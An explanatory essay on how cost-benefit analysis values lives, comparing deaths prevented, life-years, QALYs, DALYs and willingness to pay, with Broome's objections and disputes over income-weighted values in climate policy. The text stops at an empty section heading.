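# Weighing goods against lives: how cost-benefit analysis compares saving people of different ages, numbers and welfare levels

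## The question, the units and a worked case

Governments, health services and charities spend money on preventing deaths, but also on pain relief, faster roads, schools and cleaner rivers. Economists and philosophers have developed several methods for measuring these gains on one scale, so that a budget can go where it does the most good. Depending on the method, an analyst counts deaths prevented, years of life, health, wellbeing, or the money people would pay for a benefit. The choice of method matters because it can change which people the same budget helps.

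A limited budget forces officials to compare lives with other goods, even though many people would rather not. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report from ACUS, the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, explains that money spent reducing one hazard is no longer available for other uses, so any decision to reduce a risk raises the question of whether the reduction is worth its cost. An official who declines to answer that question still answers it implicitly by choosing what to fund.

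*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) describes a study of a first strike on the Soviet Union, completed in 1950 by the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. The analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage on a given budget. They left out the lives of the aircrews because they saw no way to quantify them, and so in effect gave those lives a weight of zero. The plan that came out best used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, wrote in a memo that "lives and dollars are incommensurable, but unfortunately the planners must compare them." He and his colleagues added a few months later that whichever plan the generals picked would imply some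 rate of exchange between lives and dollars.

Unstated rates can differ widely. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, calculated the cost per life saved for 57 policy choices in the United States. The median was $64,000 at the highway safety agency and $12.1 million at the workplace safety agency. Graham and Vaupel stressed that the underlying studies were rough, and there can be good reasons to spend more on reducing some risks than others, such as those people cannot avoid. But these reasons seem unlikely to justify a gap of almost 190 to one.

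### The units

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by adding up their gains and losses in money. The usual measure of a gain is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get it. The formal justification is that when the gains exceed the losses, the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, though they need not actually do so. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* gives the same justification for health and safety as for irrigation. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, rejects it for two reasons. Transfers on that scale would change market prices, so the gainers might be unable to compensate the losers, and he sees no good argument that merely possible compensation makes a policy an improvement.

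Cost-effectiveness analysis compares policies by their cost per unit of a non-money outcome, such as a death prevented or a year of healthy life. A health service can use it to compare a hepatitis treatment with a measles vaccine without putting a price on health. A finance ministry would need a price for each unit of health to judge whether the vaccine is a better buy than a bridge.

A statistical life is one expected death prevented. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, give the example of a road improvement that cuts the risk of death in the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. It might prevent no deaths, one, or several, but the expected number is one, and nobody can know in advance who would be saved. If these people would pay an average of £20 each for the improvement, they would pay £2 million together.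 That £2 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented.

A life-year is one more year of life for one person. Graham and Vaupel repeat the old observation that lives are "never saved but merely prolonged", and the added time varies. By their figures, people who die in road accidents lose an average of 41 years of life, and people who die of cancer lose an average of 16. The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the money value given to one expected extra year.

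Analysts calculate quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) by multiplying each year of life by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. Raising someone's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years also adds one QALY. The weights come mostly from surveys of how people value different states of health, and a few states get weights below zero.

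One disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Its scale runs opposite to the QALY's, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state equivalent to being dead, so a good programme gains QALYs and averts DALYs. The two measures are closely related but not exact opposites. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain that QALY weights typically reflect the preferences of a local population, while DALY weights come from international surveys that ask which of two people is healthier.

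### Three programmes, one budget

Suppose a budget can pay for only one of three programmes, and all three cost the same.

| Programme | What it does | Deaths prevented | Life-years gained | QALYs gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Saves 10 people aged 75, each of whom lives 10 more years in full health | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| B | Saves 3 people aged 25, each of whom lives 55 more years in full health | 3 | 165 | 165 |
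| C | Spares 4,000 people a year of mild chronic pain | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Programme C prevents pain that would take 0.05 of a healthy year, about 18 days, from each of 4,000 people, a total gain of 200 QALYs. So A prevents the most deaths, B adds the most life-years, and C gains the most QALYs. DALYs rank the three programmes the same way as QALYs if the analyst uses the same added years and the same weight for the pain.

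The ranking in money depends on prices. With the £2 million VSL from the road example, A is worth £20 million and B £6 million. C is worth whatever 4,000 people would pay to be rid of the pain for a year. It comes last if they would pay less than £1,500 each and first if they would pay more than £5,000 each. No price for pain relief puts B first, because preventing ten deaths is always worth more than preventing three when everyone has the same VSL.

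In this simplified case, the outcomes are certain, the survivors are healthy, nobody has dependants, and a year of life counts the same whenever it comes. In practice, analysts often discount future health, counting later years for less. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, A's 100 life-years shrink to about 85 and B's 165 to about 80, which puts A ahead again.

The measures do not always disagree like this on real programmes. Among the policies that Graham and Vaupel ranked, switching from cost per life to cost per life-year hardly changed the order (the rank correlation was 0.98), because the cheapest ways of saving lives also tended to save younger people. They concluded that the dispute might be more theoretical than practical, at least for setting priorities. That was a fair reading of their sample, which mostly compared road safety with cancer-causing chemicals, but it does not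 apply to a health service whose cheapest option helps the old.

### Four meanings of equal weight

Supporters of A, B and C can all say that they give every person equal weight. They are giving equal weight to different things.

Adding up willingness to pay gives equal weight to each dollar or pound, whoever would pay it. Rich people will pay more for the same safety because they have more money, so their safety counts for more. Suppose the 75-year-olds in programme A live in a poor district where the VSL is £500,000, while the 25-year-olds in programme B live in a rich one where it is £2 million. B now beats A by £6 million to £5 million, only because of the difference in income. Broome objects that money does not measure benefits consistently, because a pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

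Giving every life equal weight favours A. This is appealing because nobody has to judge whose survival is worth more. But it treats giving someone three more weeks as equal to giving someone fifty more years, which almost nobody believes when comparing the two directly. It also assigns no value to C, however bad the pain and however many people suffer it.

Counting each year of life equally puts B ahead of A, but it also makes saving a 75-year-old count for less than a fifth as much as saving a 25-year-old. Older people can reasonably object that this treats them unequally. When the US Environmental Protection Agency set a lower VSL for elderly people in 2003, critics called it the "senior death discount", and Banzhaf recounts how the public outcry, taken up in Congress, forced the agency to retreat. Counting only life-years also ignores how good those years are, so C still scores zero.

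C wins because each unit of wellbeing gets equal weight, but QALYs only approximate wellbeing. They measure health, and Broome notes that two people in the same state of health can differ a lot in how well their lives are going. Turner and colleagues list the health economists' slogan "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY" among the method's standard assumptions. It means that a QALY has the same value whoever gains it and however they gain it. One objection is that equal weighting makes saving someone with a chronic illness less valuable than saving someone healthy. Broome accepts that it does less good, but thinks it can still be unfair to refuse people treatment because their lives already go less well. Many people also object to C's win because it implies that sparing thousands of people a mild pain is worth more than preventing ten deaths.

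More careful calculation will not reconcile these four measures. Weighting each life equally gives the same result as weighting each year equally only when everyone saved gains the same number of years. Weighting each year equally gives the same result as weighting each unit of wellbeing equally only when all years are equally good. Pounds track wellbeing only when an extra pound does as much for one person as for another. When people differ in age, health and income, anyone who wants to treat them as equals has to say in which respect.

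### What death takes from a person

The choice between counting lives and counting years turns partly on why death is bad for the person who dies. On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person by the amount of good life it takes away. To measure the harm, one compares the life she had with the longer life she would otherwise have had. If she dies at age *a*, would have lived to age *b*, and would have had a steady level of wellbeing *w* in between, then

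harm of death = *w* × (*b* − *a*).

If wellbeing varies from year to year, the harm of death is the total wellbeing the person would have had in the lost years. If wellbeing is equal in every year, the harm in the worked case is 55*w* for death at 25 and 10*w* for death at 75, so the earlier death is five and a half times as bad for the person who dies. Broome defends the corresponding view of rescue, that the value of extending a life is the total wellbeing in the added time.

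The account depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can be hard to establish. Graham and Vaupel calculated 41 years for road deaths by assuming that the victims would have had the same prospects as everyone else. Richard Zeckhauser and Donald Shepard put the figure at 25, allowing for the chance that victims are frailer or more accident-prone than average.

Wellbeing also needs a zero point, which here is the neutral level for living longer, where more life is neither better nor worse for the person. Cullity, reviewing Broome's *Weighing Lives*, points out that Broome distinguishes this from the neutral level for adding a new person to the world, which may be higher. A life could therefore be worth continuing even if starting it would not make the world better.

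The most contestable step is adding up wellbeing over time. Perhaps a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when the totals are equal. Cullity's example is Nelson Mandela, whose life as a whole seems better because he triumphed over his years in prison, although those years were bad. Broome admits he knows of few theoretical arguments that would settle the matter, and he offers simple addition as a default until someone gives a good reason to abandon it. The ratio of five and a half to one relies on this default, so it is provisional too. It also measures only the harm to the person who dies. It leaves out other people's grief, and any duty a health service might have to treat a 75-year-old equally even if she has less to lose.

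### Two traditions

Economists who worked on transport and the environment used willingness to pay to include lives in cost-benefit analysis, while health economists developed QALYs for cost-effectiveness analysis. The methods still reflect this split, although both traditions go back in part to American military planning.

Before they used willingness to pay, British transport economists valued a life mainly by the person's output. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that in 1956 D. J. Reynolds put the cost of a road death at £2,000 (about £41,000 in 2011 prices), counting medical and other direct costs and the victim's future production minus future consumption. Retired people consume without producing, so their deaths could count as a saving. In 1967 R. F. F. Dawson added a minimum of £5,000 for pain, grief and suffering so that every age group had a positive value.

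The alternative grew out of RAND's trouble with the Air Force. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, argued in a 1963 dissertation that spending on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at at least $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on costs and on how many lives the capsule would save. In 1968 his supervisor, Thomas Schelling, asked instead what a lower risk of death was worth to the people who might die. The idea took time to reach policy. Marketplace (2019) recounts that the economist Kip Viscusi used Schelling's approach when he came in to settle a dispute between two US agencies over whether a rule on labelling dangerous workplace chemicals was worth its cost. In Britain, according to Hansard (1988), a transport minister cited research on willingness to pay when he proposed to raise the value of a road death from £283,000 to £500,000.

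Cost-effectiveness analysis began in the 1950s as a way to choose weapons. *The QALY at 50* (Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, 2022) traces its first health-related use to the early 1960s, when planners compared designs for nuclear shelters by dividing their cost by the number of lives they would presumably save, without considering the survivors' quality of life. Herbert Klarman added quality of life in a 1968 study of kidney disease, in which he credited transplant patients with about a quarter more quality-adjusted life than patients on dialysis, though he had no data for that figure. In 1970 George Torrance in Ontario, and Sol Fanshel and James Bush in New York, independently proposed ways to get quality weights by asking people to make trade-offs.

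Britain's National Health Service became one of the most important users of the QALY. In *Quantifying life*, MacKillop and Sheard (2018) judge that willingness to pay did not suit a universal, tax-funded service that charges patients nothing, and that rising costs in the 1970s left officials needing a measure of what the money achieved. Australia began to require economic evaluations of new medicines around 1990, and Canada and Britain later did the same. A 1993 World Bank report introduced the DALY as a measure of disease worldwide.

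The two traditions also disagree about what to increase. Analysts who use willingness to pay value every kind of good by people's own preferences. Those who use QALYs typically treat health itself as the goal, which excludes patients' incomes from the calculation but also excludes goods such as roads and schools. A single government can therefore contradict itself. Its transport ministry, using one value for every death, would choose A over B, while its health service, counting undiscounted QALYs, would choose B over A.

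## From small risks to a money value for a life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Their VSL, calculated as in the road example, is $500 ÷ (1/10,000), or $5 million, which is also the total the group would pay. Nobody in the group has said what they would pay to escape certain death, and few could raise $5 million.

### The formula

Economists derive the VSL from a model of one person who has an amount of money *m* and a probability *p* of dying. Her utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, is *u*(*m*) if she lives and *v*(*m*) if she dies. Money can matter in both cases, because she may care what she leaves to her family. Her expected utility is

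(1 − *p*) × *u*(*m*) + *p* × *v*(*m*).

A small cut in her risk, Δ*p*, raises this by Δ*p* × [*u*(*m*) − *v*(*m*)]. Paying a small sum, Δ*m*, lowers it by Δ*m* × [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*m*) + *p* × *v*′(*m*)], where *u*′ and *v*′ are the marginal utilities of money, meaning what one more dollar adds to her utility if she lives and if she dies. The most she would pay is the sum at which the loss cancels the gain, so

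VSL = Δ*m* / Δ*p* = [*u*(*m*) − *v*(*m*)] / [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*m*) + *p* × *v*′(*m*)].

The numerator is the marginal utility of survival, or how much better it is for her to live than to die. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of money. Dividing the first by the second converts the benefit of survival into dollars, based on how much an extra dollar is expected to benefit her.

The VSL rises with wealth for two reasons. A richer person usually has more to lose by dying, which raises the numerator, and an extra dollar benefits her less, which lowers the denominator. Suppose her utility is ln(*m*/$50,000) if she lives, where *m* is her lifetime wealth, and zero if she dies, regardless of what she leaves behind. If her risk of dying is close to zero, doubling her wealth from $1.5 million to $3 million more than doubles her VSL, from about $5.1 million to about $12.3 million.

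A person's VSL also rises with the risk she already faces, as long as money is worth more to her alive than dead. Someone who will probably die anyway gives up little by spending money now. In the illustration, a person with a 50 per cent chance of dying has twice the VSL of someone in almost no danger. The effect is tiny for everyday hazards. Raising the existing risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds less than 0.1 per cent to the VSL.

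The formula holds only for small changes in risk. The person with $1.5 million would pay about $510 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which matches her VSL of $5.1 million. To escape certain death she would pay at most $1.45 million, because if she paid more, she would consider her remaining life worse than death. Her VSL is therefore the rate at which she would trade money for small reductions in risk, not the total she would pay to save her life.

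### Wage premiums

The most common way to measure the VSL from people's behaviour is to look at pay in dangerous jobs. Analysts use data on many workers to estimate how the annual wage depends on age, education, the features of the job and the yearly risk of a fatal accident. If otherwise similar workers earn $1,400 more a year for an extra 1 in 5,000 risk of death, the implied VSL is $7 million. The analysis also has to account for non-fatal injuries and workers' compensation insurance, or the estimate will mix the value of avoiding death with the value of avoiding injury.

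The economist Abelson, whose earlier work supplied Australia's official VSL, reviews this evidence in *The value of life revisited* (2024). One of the larger meta-analyses he describes, by Keller and colleagues in 2021, started from 1,455 studies and kept 120. About 32 of the 120 relied on wage differences. The median VSL was $8.7 million for labour markets and $5.3 million for transport safety, in 2019 US dollars. The estimates varied so much between settings that Keller and colleagues advised governments to choose a value from a similar setting.

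Wage studies draw on real choices about jobs and pay, but they are reliable only if workers know the risks. Viscusi and Aldy found that workers' beliefs about danger correlate strongly with official injury rates. This is only partly reassuring, because a roofer may know that roofing is more dangerous than office work without knowing how much more, and the VSL depends on the size of that difference. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, also doubts that many workers have enough information, or enough choice of employers, for their pay to reflect the risk.

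The studies also cover an unrepresentative group of people. They tend to concentrate on well-paid industries, although American workers in farming, forestry and fishing died at a rate of 18.6 per 100,000 in 2021, against 3.7 for all workers. People who choose dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than others do.

Abelson also objects that researchers often use pay before tax, even though workers keep only part of a wage premium. At a marginal tax rate of 30 per cent, that makes the VSL 43 per cent too high. If all the studies behind the $8.7 million median had made this mistake, the corrected figure would be about $6.1 million.

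### Surveys

The alternative is to ask people. In contingent valuation, an interviewer describes a reduction in risk and asks how much the respondent would pay for it. In a choice experiment, respondents pick between options, such as two driving routes with different tolls, journey times and accident rates, and the analyst works out from their choices how they trade money against risk. Surveys can cover retired people and others missing from wage data, and analysts can base the questions on the specific risk that a policy would reduce.

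The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a large meta-analysis of surveys in 2012. As Abelson recounts, it started from 856 VSL estimates with a median of $2.4 million and a mean of $6.1 million in 2005 dollars, because a minority of very high values pulled the mean up. The analysts then screened the estimates for quality, excluded answers about how much compensation people would want, and tested what explained the remaining differences. They recommended $3.0 million for OECD countries and $3.6 million for the European Union, with a range of 50 per cent either side.

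Their most awkward finding was that the VSL fell as the risk reduction in the question got larger. In theory, people should pay about five times as much to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000 as to remove one of 1 in 10,000. If someone offers $500 for the smaller reduction and $750 for the larger, her first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and her second implies $1.5 million. A tight budget could explain some of this for large risks, but not for sums this small. More likely, people find small probabilities hard to tell apart, so the researcher's choice of risk partly determines the result.

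Two Australian road surveys produced very different VSLs. A pilot study for New South Wales, with 213 respondents, put the VSL at A$6.4 million for urban roads in 2007 prices. It told respondents the number of deaths on each route but not the probability of dying on a trip, so they had to guess how many other drivers there were. A later national survey of 3,844 people produced a VSL of A$1.86 million, which Abelson calls extraordinarily low but does not try to explain.

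### Faults that affect both methods

Researchers and journals may be less likely to publish low or implausible estimates, which would bias the average published estimate upwards. Viscusi found in 2018 that complete sets of wage estimates were fairly representative, but that sets containing only researchers' best estimates were biased slightly upwards. Masterman and Viscusi found a much larger bias in surveys, and recommended that other rich countries use the American wage figure, adjusted for income. Abelson finds this a little strange, since surveys usually give lower values than wage studies do. But both findings can be true, because published surveys can overstate what respondents would pay while wage studies give higher values for other reasons, including tax.

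Another difficulty is the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, which is the least money a person would take in return for a loss or an added risk. In the illustration above, the two should be almost equal. The person with $1.5 million would pay about $510 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk and would need about 22 cents more to take on the same risk. Yet one review of survey evidence found that people on average demanded 7.2 times as much as they would pay, and another found a ratio of 3.3. Limited budgets cannot explain much of this gap when the sums are small. People may simply mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, or may think about the two questions differently.

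The gap might also explain why wage studies give high values, because a wage premium looks more like compensation for accepting danger than a payment for safety. However, Kniesner and colleagues (2014) found no statistically significant difference between the pay workers gave up when they moved to safer jobs and the pay they gained when they moved to riskier ones. Abelson is not convinced, because a worker who takes a safer job could equally be described as accepting a lower wage. He favours using willingness to pay to decide how much to spend on safety, but grants that willingness to accept suits the idea that people have a right not to be put in danger.

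In 2021 Banzhaf combined eight models from recent meta-analyses of American evidence, weighting each by his own judgement of its quality. His central VSL was $7.0 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. That seems a fair summary of the evidence. It is precise enough to reject a rule that costs $100 million per death prevented and to approve one that costs $1 million, but it leaves the decision unclear for a wide range of costs in between.

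### What governments use now

American departments use values near or above the top of that range, though part of the difference is inflation. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the figures for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department starts from a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013, taken from a review of studies, and raises it each year for inflation and real earnings. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, gives almost the same number. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells its analysts to update an older figure and apply it whatever the age or income of the people affected.

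In Britain, the VSL is called the "value of a prevented fatality". HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising spending, refers officials to the transport department's data book for the figure. The safety regulator, HSE, gives its own figure in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*.

| Body | Value per death prevented | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kearsley, for HHS | $14.1 million for 2026 (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 |
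| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| EPA | $7.4 million, before updating | 2006 |
| HSE, United Kingdom | £2.264 million | 2025 |

The British figure is about a fifth of the American ones at recent exchange rates. It consists of £1.694 million of "human cost" and £570,000 of financial cost. Higher American incomes explain only part of the gap. Abelson points to the American reliance on wage studies and, citing Jones-Lee and Spackman, notes that British officials chose the median survey answer over the mean partly because it was closer to the values they already used. The British road value still rests on old fieldwork. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that his department updated its figure, then £1.14 million, every year for inflation and growth (Hansard 2002). TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* reports that the method for measuring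 willingness to pay has not changed since 1997.

An agency that has an official value for a life is not obliged to use it. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The agency still counted what limits on these pollutants cost companies.

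### Broome's objection

In *Trying to value a life*, Broome (1978) raised a problem that better surveys and tax corrections would not solve. He applied the compensation test behind cost-benefit analysis to projects that cause deaths, assuming that the gainers actually pay the losers. Suppose a project will kill a particular man at once, and he cannot leave money to anyone. No finite sum would compensate him, because he could not use it once he was dead. His death therefore counts as an infinite cost, and the analyst must reject the project even if it spares millions of people great suffering, a conclusion Broome thought plainly wrong.

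The economist E. J. Mishan had offered a solution in 1969. Governments rarely know whom a project will kill, so the analyst can add up the compensation that everyone would want for a small extra risk, which is finite. The person in the earlier illustration would accept about $510 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about $690,000 for a 1 in 10 risk and $43.5 million for an even chance, but no sum for certain death. If one of 10,000 people like her will die and nobody knows which, they would accept $5.1 million in total, but no finite sum would be enough if everyone knew who would die.

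Broome argued that ignorance of the victim's name cannot make that much difference, and gave a series of cases to show it:

- The government must decide today, and tomorrow everyone will learn who is going to die. The project passes today and would fail by an infinite margin tomorrow.
- A computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. The project passes as long as nobody opens it.
- The government knows the names and has not told the people concerned. It might be closing the only clinic for a fatal disease while the test results sit in its own laboratory.
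- One project will kill a known person, and another will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet name. The method favours the second.
- People ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million and ask nothing for it. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random at no cost.

In each case particular people will die, and the compensation looks low only because they do not know that they are the ones. The government does not know who they are either, but it knows that someone will die and that no payment will make up for it. Broome argued that a project that kills somebody cannot be justified on the ground that nobody loses.

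He argued that money, as a measure, is "not long enough to encompass life and death", and did not conclude that life is infinitely valuable. Similarly, if no number of roses would compensate someone for a day of rain, that shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses. A compensation test can show that a project is good, but failing the test does not show that the project is bad, so the test gives no guidance on projects that kill people.

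Broome allowed one theoretical exception. A utilitarian could measure the victim's loss by the money that would have to be taken from him to leave him as badly off as death would, and then weight that sum by what money is worth to the victim. The result might be finite, but Broome saw no real prospect of calculating it.

### The reply from consent

Economists who defend the method answer that governments have to decide before anyone knows who will die, and that what matters then is whether people accept the risk. Mishan, whom Broome quotes, argues that each person knows his own interest best, so the sum he would take for a risk is the right measure of its cost to him. People accept small risks of death for money or convenience whenever they drive to work. If a government approves only projects whose benefits exceed the compensation people would want, and pays that compensation, then everyone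 can expect at the outset to gain, even though a few will die.

Broome replied that people give such consent only because they don't know who will die. The person who will die has an interest in refusing every offer, and would refuse if he knew.

The appeal to consent answers some of his cases better than others. Agreement means little when the government is hiding the relevant facts, so a defender can condemn the sealed box and the secret test results and still trust people's choices about risks that nobody could foresee. The 1 in 10 million case shows a fault in how people perceive small risks. Someone with a VSL of $5.1 million should want 51 cents for such a risk. Across 50 million people, that comes to $25.5 million, the full value of five deaths. The choice between one known victim and a thousand unknown ones is much harder to answer. A defender can say that the known victim has not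 consented and the thousand have, but most people would still not choose the project that kills a thousand.

In practice, governments also seldom ask for consent from the people they expose to a risk, and seldom compensate them. They use an average value, estimated from other people's wages or survey answers, for everyone. That may be a sensible estimate of what people would agree to, but the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.

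### Valuing a risk and valuing a death

Broome later approached the question through expected utility theory. In this theory, the value of an uncertain prospect is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A risk is bad only because the thing risked is bad. Saving someone from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is therefore worth one ten-thousandth as much, in utility, as saving her from certain death.

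His argument starts with *n* people who are alike in every way that affects the value of their lives. A threat will kill one of them at random unless society spends an amount *c* to stop it. If society pays, everyone lives and *c* is gone. If it does not, there are *n* possible outcomes, each with a probability of 1/*n*, and in each of them exactly one person is dead and the money is saved. Since the people are alike, these outcomes are equally bad, and their average is just the value of one death with no money spent. The gain from acting is

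value of (everyone alive, *c* spent) − value of (one person dead, nothing spent).

If the threat is instead certain to kill one named member of the group, the two outcomes to compare are the same as before, so the gain and the largest *c* that society should be willing to spend are also the same. A statistical life and an identified life therefore have equal value. In a real population, people differ, and the value of a statistical life is roughly the average of the values of the individual lives.

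This argument keeps the central claim of the 1978 paper, that not knowing the victim's name makes a death no less bad, but it no longer gives a life infinite money value. The amount *c* is what society should give up to prevent the death, whereas the earlier argument used what the victim would demand to accept it. The result depends on judging outcomes for society by expected utility. It also leaves out fairness, which Broome treats separately and which may favour the known victim.

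The EPA says that it "does not place a dollar value on individual lives" and values only small reductions in risk. HM Treasury also says that its figure "is not the value of a life", but adds that leaving the figure out would treat safety as worth nothing. Both are right about what researchers measure, because a person's VSL can differ greatly from what she would pay, or accept, when death is certain, as the earlier illustration showed.

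But once an agency uses the figure to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, it is also valuing deaths. If HHS values each expected death at $14.1 million and turns down a rule that would prevent one for $20 million, it has judged that preventing that death is not worth $20 million, whoever the person turns out to be. The EPA has proposed replacing the VSL with a value per "micro-risk", a one in a million chance of dying. A VSL of $14.1 million equals $14.10 per micro-risk. The new label may avoid some misunderstanding, but, as the agency says, it would not change the theory or the total benefits.

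The disagreement matters for rescues. HM Treasury tells officials not to use its values in emergencies, and Abelson thinks, as most people would, that it would be odd to let a sailor drown off Western Australia because saving him would cost A$5.6 million when the official VSL is A$5.4 million. If Broome is right, though, the sailor's life is worth no more than a statistical one, so spending more on him needs another reason, such as fairness to him or other people's concern for a person in visible danger. That reason also has to be weighed against other deaths. If road schemes that would each prevent one death for A$5.4 million are waiting for funds, a A$54 million rescue uses money that could have prevented ten deaths.

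## Rich and poor: whose willingness to pay counts

A person's VSL rises with her wealth, so an analyst who adds up unadjusted willingness to pay values the lives of the rich above those of the poor. Programme B, which saves three people aged 25, is worth $36 million at an illustrative VSL of $12 million. In a country with a twentieth of the income, the same programme is worth $1.8 million if the VSL is proportional to income. Each survivor gains 55 years in both countries, but if the programme cost $5 million, it would pass a cost-benefit test only in the richer country.

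The gap could be even wider. Economists measure how the VSL changes with income by its income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 1 makes the VSL proportional to income. Lisa Robinson and two colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019 and arrived at an average of 1.5 for applying American values to poorer countries. At that elasticity, B would be worth about $400,000 in the poorer country.

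These figures may well accurately describe what people would pay. Someone who lives on $3,000 a year cannot spend much on safety without going short of food. The dispute is about whether an analyst can add such sums to determine which policy does the most good.

### Two climate disputes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, faced this problem in 1995. Economists contributing to its second assessment report suggested, as a first approximation, that each country's VSL was proportional to its income. Governments of poor countries objected that this made one American life worth about 20 Indian lives. After several months of argument, the panel changed the report's summary for policymakers but left the disputed passage in the main text.

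David Pearce, the economist responsible for the passage, said afterwards that it reported actual studies of what people would pay. He and his co-authors had also pointed out that weights could remove the gap. If an American has 20 times an Indian's income, dividing each person's willingness to pay by their income makes the two lives count equally. Broome thinks that critics misread the economists, and that the economists invited this by using "value" loosely for either a sum of money or an amount of good. The economists also left out what he considers the real reason for weights, which is that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

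The same question arose again over the social cost of carbon. In its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the EPA defines this as the money value of the net harm from emitting one metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. The agency projected population, income and emissions, used a climate model to turn the emissions into temperatures, estimated the damage and discounted it back to the year of the emission. It did this with three damage models and three discount rates, then averaged across the damage models. Its preferred figure rose from $51 to $190 a ton (Shimberg 2023). In peer-review comments published by the agency, the economist Maureen Cropper called the work "a huge advance" (EPA 2023).

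Deaths made up more than half of the new figure. The EPA assumed that the VSL in each country was proportional to income per person, so one Swiss life counted about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. It stressed that these numbers were estimates of what an average resident would pay to reduce a risk, given that resident's income, and did not reflect the "value" it placed on people in different parts of the world. Broome replies that the agency then added the numbers into a total meant to guide decisions. Anyone who uses that total treats preventing one Swiss death as doing as much good as preventing 20 Bangladeshi ones. The EPA applied no weights across countries, an option the economists of 1995 had at least left open.

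The effect of equal treatment on the social cost of carbon is less obvious. If analysts replaced the national values with a single worldwide average, the total cost assigned to deaths would stay the same as long as deaths were spread evenly across the world's population. It would rise if poor countries suffered more than their share of deaths, and much further if analysts used the American VSL everywhere.

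The estimate has since lost most of its use, because the EPA has little reason to calculate the value of greenhouse-gas limits it no longer sets. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had set the government's figures and told the EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. In February 2026 the EPA (2026) announced that it was repealing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. In September it revoked the limits on power plants, according to *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant Rules* (Gross, 2026).

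### The compensation test

The EPA justified adding up unweighted sums by the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test, which underlies cost-benefit analysis. A change passes the test if the gainers could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Nicholas Kaldor proposed the test in 1939, and John Hicks endorsed it the same year. It appealed because it avoided comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. According to Broome, neither economist gave an argument that a change that passes the test is good.

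Broome's counterexample borrows two characters from a biblical parable. Dives lives in a castle, and Lazarus's hovel at the gate slightly spoils his view. Suppose Dives would pay $10,000 to have the hovel moved to a worse neighbourhood, and Lazarus, who is very poor, would agree to move for $2,000. The move passes the test because Dives would pay $8,000 more than Lazarus would accept. If Dives pays, both men are better off. If Lazarus is moved without payment, Dives gets a slightly better view and Lazarus gets a worse home, but the move still counts as an improvement under the test.

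In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can also give contradictory results. In one example, Ann has two loaves of bread and Bob has one cheese. A change would leave Ann with one loaf and Bob with two cheeses. Both would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of either.

- The change passes. Bob could give Ann his extra cheese, which would leave her with a loaf and a cheese, better than her two loaves, and leave him no worse off than before.
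- Reversing the change also passes. Ann could give Bob her extra loaf, which would leave him with a loaf and a cheese, better than his two cheeses, and leave her no worse off than she was after the first change.

Each situation is therefore better than the other, which is impossible. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This stops Ann and Bob from going back and forth, but it does not help Lazarus. After moving, he could never pay Dives enough to let him return, so the reversal fails and the original move is still approved.

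In 1955, Terence Gorman showed that Scitovsky's stricter test is also flawed, because it can rank one situation above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. An official who approved three changes in a row, each of which passed the test, could end up back at the start. This can happen because the test measures each change from a new starting point, and what people would pay depends on what they already have.

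Broome concludes that the test was thoroughly discredited 70 years ago. These results show that a surplus of willingness to pay alone does not prove that a policy makes things better, so anyone who relies on one needs another reason. Some unweighted analyses may still give the right answer.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

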